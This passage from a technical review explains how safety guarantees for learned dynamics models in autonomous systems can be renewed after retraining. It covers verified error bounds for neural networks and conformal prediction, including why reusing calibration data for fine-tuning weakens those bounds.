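If the change affects only one region, the engineer can renew the guarantee there or accept a lower one, as Lutz and colleagues do. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), the system learns new disturbance limits while it operates, so its safe set has to be recomputed. Until the new set is ready, the system stays inside a smaller set where the old assumptions still hold.

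The old guarantee can also fail because the planner has changed. An abstraction with control inputs covers a new planner only if someone checks the planner's choices against it. If the new network predicts that an input leads to C, a planner that trusts the network will choose that input even when its old successors include an unsafe cell. Aswani and colleagues' scheme prevents this by requiring every input to pass the check on the fixed model as well. An abstraction built for one particular controller doesn't cover a new planner.

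A third problem arises when the old bound was statistical. If each bound can fail with probability 5%, the intersection of the old and new bounds can fail with probability up to 10%, and the intersection of ten bounds with probability up to 50%. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) avoids this by assuming that all confidence intervals, over every update, hold together with a stated probability. Without such a joint bound, an engineer could allow a 2.5% chance of failure for the first bound, 1.25% for the second, and so on, which keeps the total below 5%. Each new bound then needs more data than the last.

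### Renewing the bound when the equations are known

Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate equations they already have, because the network is easier to analyze. Mathiesen and colleagues certify the error of such networks. Their program divides the state space into boxes and replaces the equations in each box with a linear formula plus a range for what the formula leaves out. It then uses a verifier to check whether the network can differ from the formula, including that range, by ε or more.

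If the verifier finds no state in the box where the network's error may exceed ε, the program certifies the box. Otherwise, it tests the state on the original equations. It records a counterexample if the error there actually exceeds ε, and halves the box if the apparent violation came from the linear formula. On a desktop processor, the program took between 0.35 and 95 seconds to certify each of ten networks with three layers of 64 units. The largest system had seven variables. An earlier method finished only two of the ten within an hour.

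After retraining, the engineer can keep the linear formulas, their ranges and the old boxes, and rerun only the verifier's queries, two for each output in each box. The formulas and ranges depend only on the equations, so they remain valid for any network, and the old boxes still cover the state space. If the aim is a smaller error bound than before, some boxes will need more cuts. This reuse follows from how the proof works, but Mathiesen and colleagues didn't test it on a retrained network.

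One of their tests shows why a low average error can't replace the proof. A network predicted a whole 50-step trajectory for a system with two variables. Its mean squared error on held-out data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045, less than half the tolerance of 0.1. In 162.6 seconds, the program certified 99.03% of the domain but found 29 counterexamples. They came from only two starting states, both near a corner, where training data are often sparse. For each state, the error exceeded the tolerance at several steps of the trajectory.

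An engineer could still use a partly certified network by giving every abstraction cell that overlaps the uncertified 0.97% a transition to every other cell, or by treating those cells as unsafe. Mathiesen and colleagues also suggest letting ε vary across the state space. Separate bounds for each box would help with reuse. For example, if the proved error bound in a box is 0.03 and the update changes the output there by at most 0.05, the new error is at most 0.08, so the box meets a tolerance of 0.1 without a new query.

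When there are no equations, the engineer can still bound the difference between the new network and the old one and add it to the old error bound. Mathiesen and colleagues compared a network with five layers of 1,024 units, trained on a chaotic three-variable system, with a copy that had 128 units per layer. The tolerance was 0.6 on a domain 60 units wide in each direction. The comparison took 89 hours and 13 minutes and covered about 3.5 million boxes. The method works for networks of different sizes, but tools that bound the difference directly are probably faster for a lightly fine-tuned network.

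### Statistical bounds for unknown dynamics

For a system without known equations, engineers often use conformal prediction, which turns measured errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer records 99 transitions that the network never trained on and sorts the prediction errors by size. The 90th smallest is a 90% error bound for one new transition. If the new transition comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 90 with probability 90%. In general, for n recorded errors and a failure probability α, the bound is the error in place

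(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

This bound is weaker than the one an abstraction needs, because it holds for a random state rather than every state. The 10% of states that violate it could all lie in the same few cells. The engineer could calibrate each cell separately, but a 99.9% bound would need at least 999 transitions per cell, or about ten million for a grid of 10,000 cells. Even then, rare states within a cell could violate the bound. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set need not be close to the full set of states the system can reach.

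Renewing a conformal bound takes little computation. The engineer runs the new network on the recorded transitions and sorts the errors again, which is much faster than bounding a network over a grid. The difficulty is keeping the calibration data out of training.

### Why fine-tuning on the calibration data invalidates the bound

New data from a robot are scarce, but using the same transitions for fine-tuning and calibration makes the bound too small. Fine-tuning makes the errors on those transitions smaller than the errors on new ones, so a new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the network memorizes all 99 transitions, every recorded error is zero, and so is the bound, even though the network can still make errors on new transitions.

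Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, measured how much coverage image classifiers lose when the calibration data are also used for tuning. The loss was negligible for methods that tune only a few parameters, but large for fine-tuning and for a method that tunes a whole vector of parameters. With the vector method, the loss grew by more than half as they let more of the parameters change, and fell by about half when they increased the calibration set from 6,000 images to 10,000. A robot that adjusts two or three coefficients might therefore lose little coverage by reusing its calibration data, but an engineer who fine-tunes a whole dynamics model should expect a noticeable loss.

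The simplest remedy is to calibrate again on separate data. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) proves that this restores the guarantee after fitting on shared data has broken it. *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) instead adapts medical image classifiers without using the labels, treating the calibration and test images alike. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same labeled data to adapt and calibrate, but repeats the procedure for every test image. Repeating it for every state wouldn't work for a grid abstraction, which has to cover infinitely many states.

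Even a calibration set that is never used for training can stop supporting the guarantee if the engineer keeps retraining until the bound looks good, because the choice of network then depends on the calibration data. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) compares reusing one calibration set with using a fresh set at each stage. In one simulation, coverage after three stages was about 82% either way. In an example built to expose the problem, reuse gave 24.4% coverage against a target of 25%, while fresh data gave 27.3%. The shortfall was small, but it shows that a good result in one test doesn't establish a guarantee.

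Sharing one bound among thousands of cells causes a related problem, because an unlucky calibration set makes the bound too small in all of them. The usual conformal guarantee allows this, since it holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (Balinsky and Balinsky, 2025) adds a correction so that, with high probability, one calibration set can be used for many predictions, and tests it on an image classifier.

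### A bound renewed after the last update

The closest recent work on a dynamics model that keeps changing renews the bound instead of reusing it. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a neural dynamics model and a controller together, and fine-tune the model in every round on trajectories from the latest controller. Only the finished pair gets a guarantee. They compute the error bounds from 1,000 new trajectories, then use these bounds to check N = 2,000 further starting states. If V of those pass, the probability that the real system stays safe is at least

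(V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

Here α is the failure probability of the error bounds, and δ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states, which must be independent of the calibration data. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee can't exceed about 83%, even if all 2,000 starting states pass. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method still gave high guarantees at 50 steps, while none of the competing controllers had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

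These error bounds cover whole trajectories under one controller, so a new controller needs new calibration trajectories even if the dynamics model stays the same. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) calibrates the prediction error of a least-squares model instead of its reachable sets, because the controller affects that error only through the inaccuracy of the model. This should make the calibration less sensitive to controller changes, but the guarantee still applies to the conditions under which the engineer collected the data.
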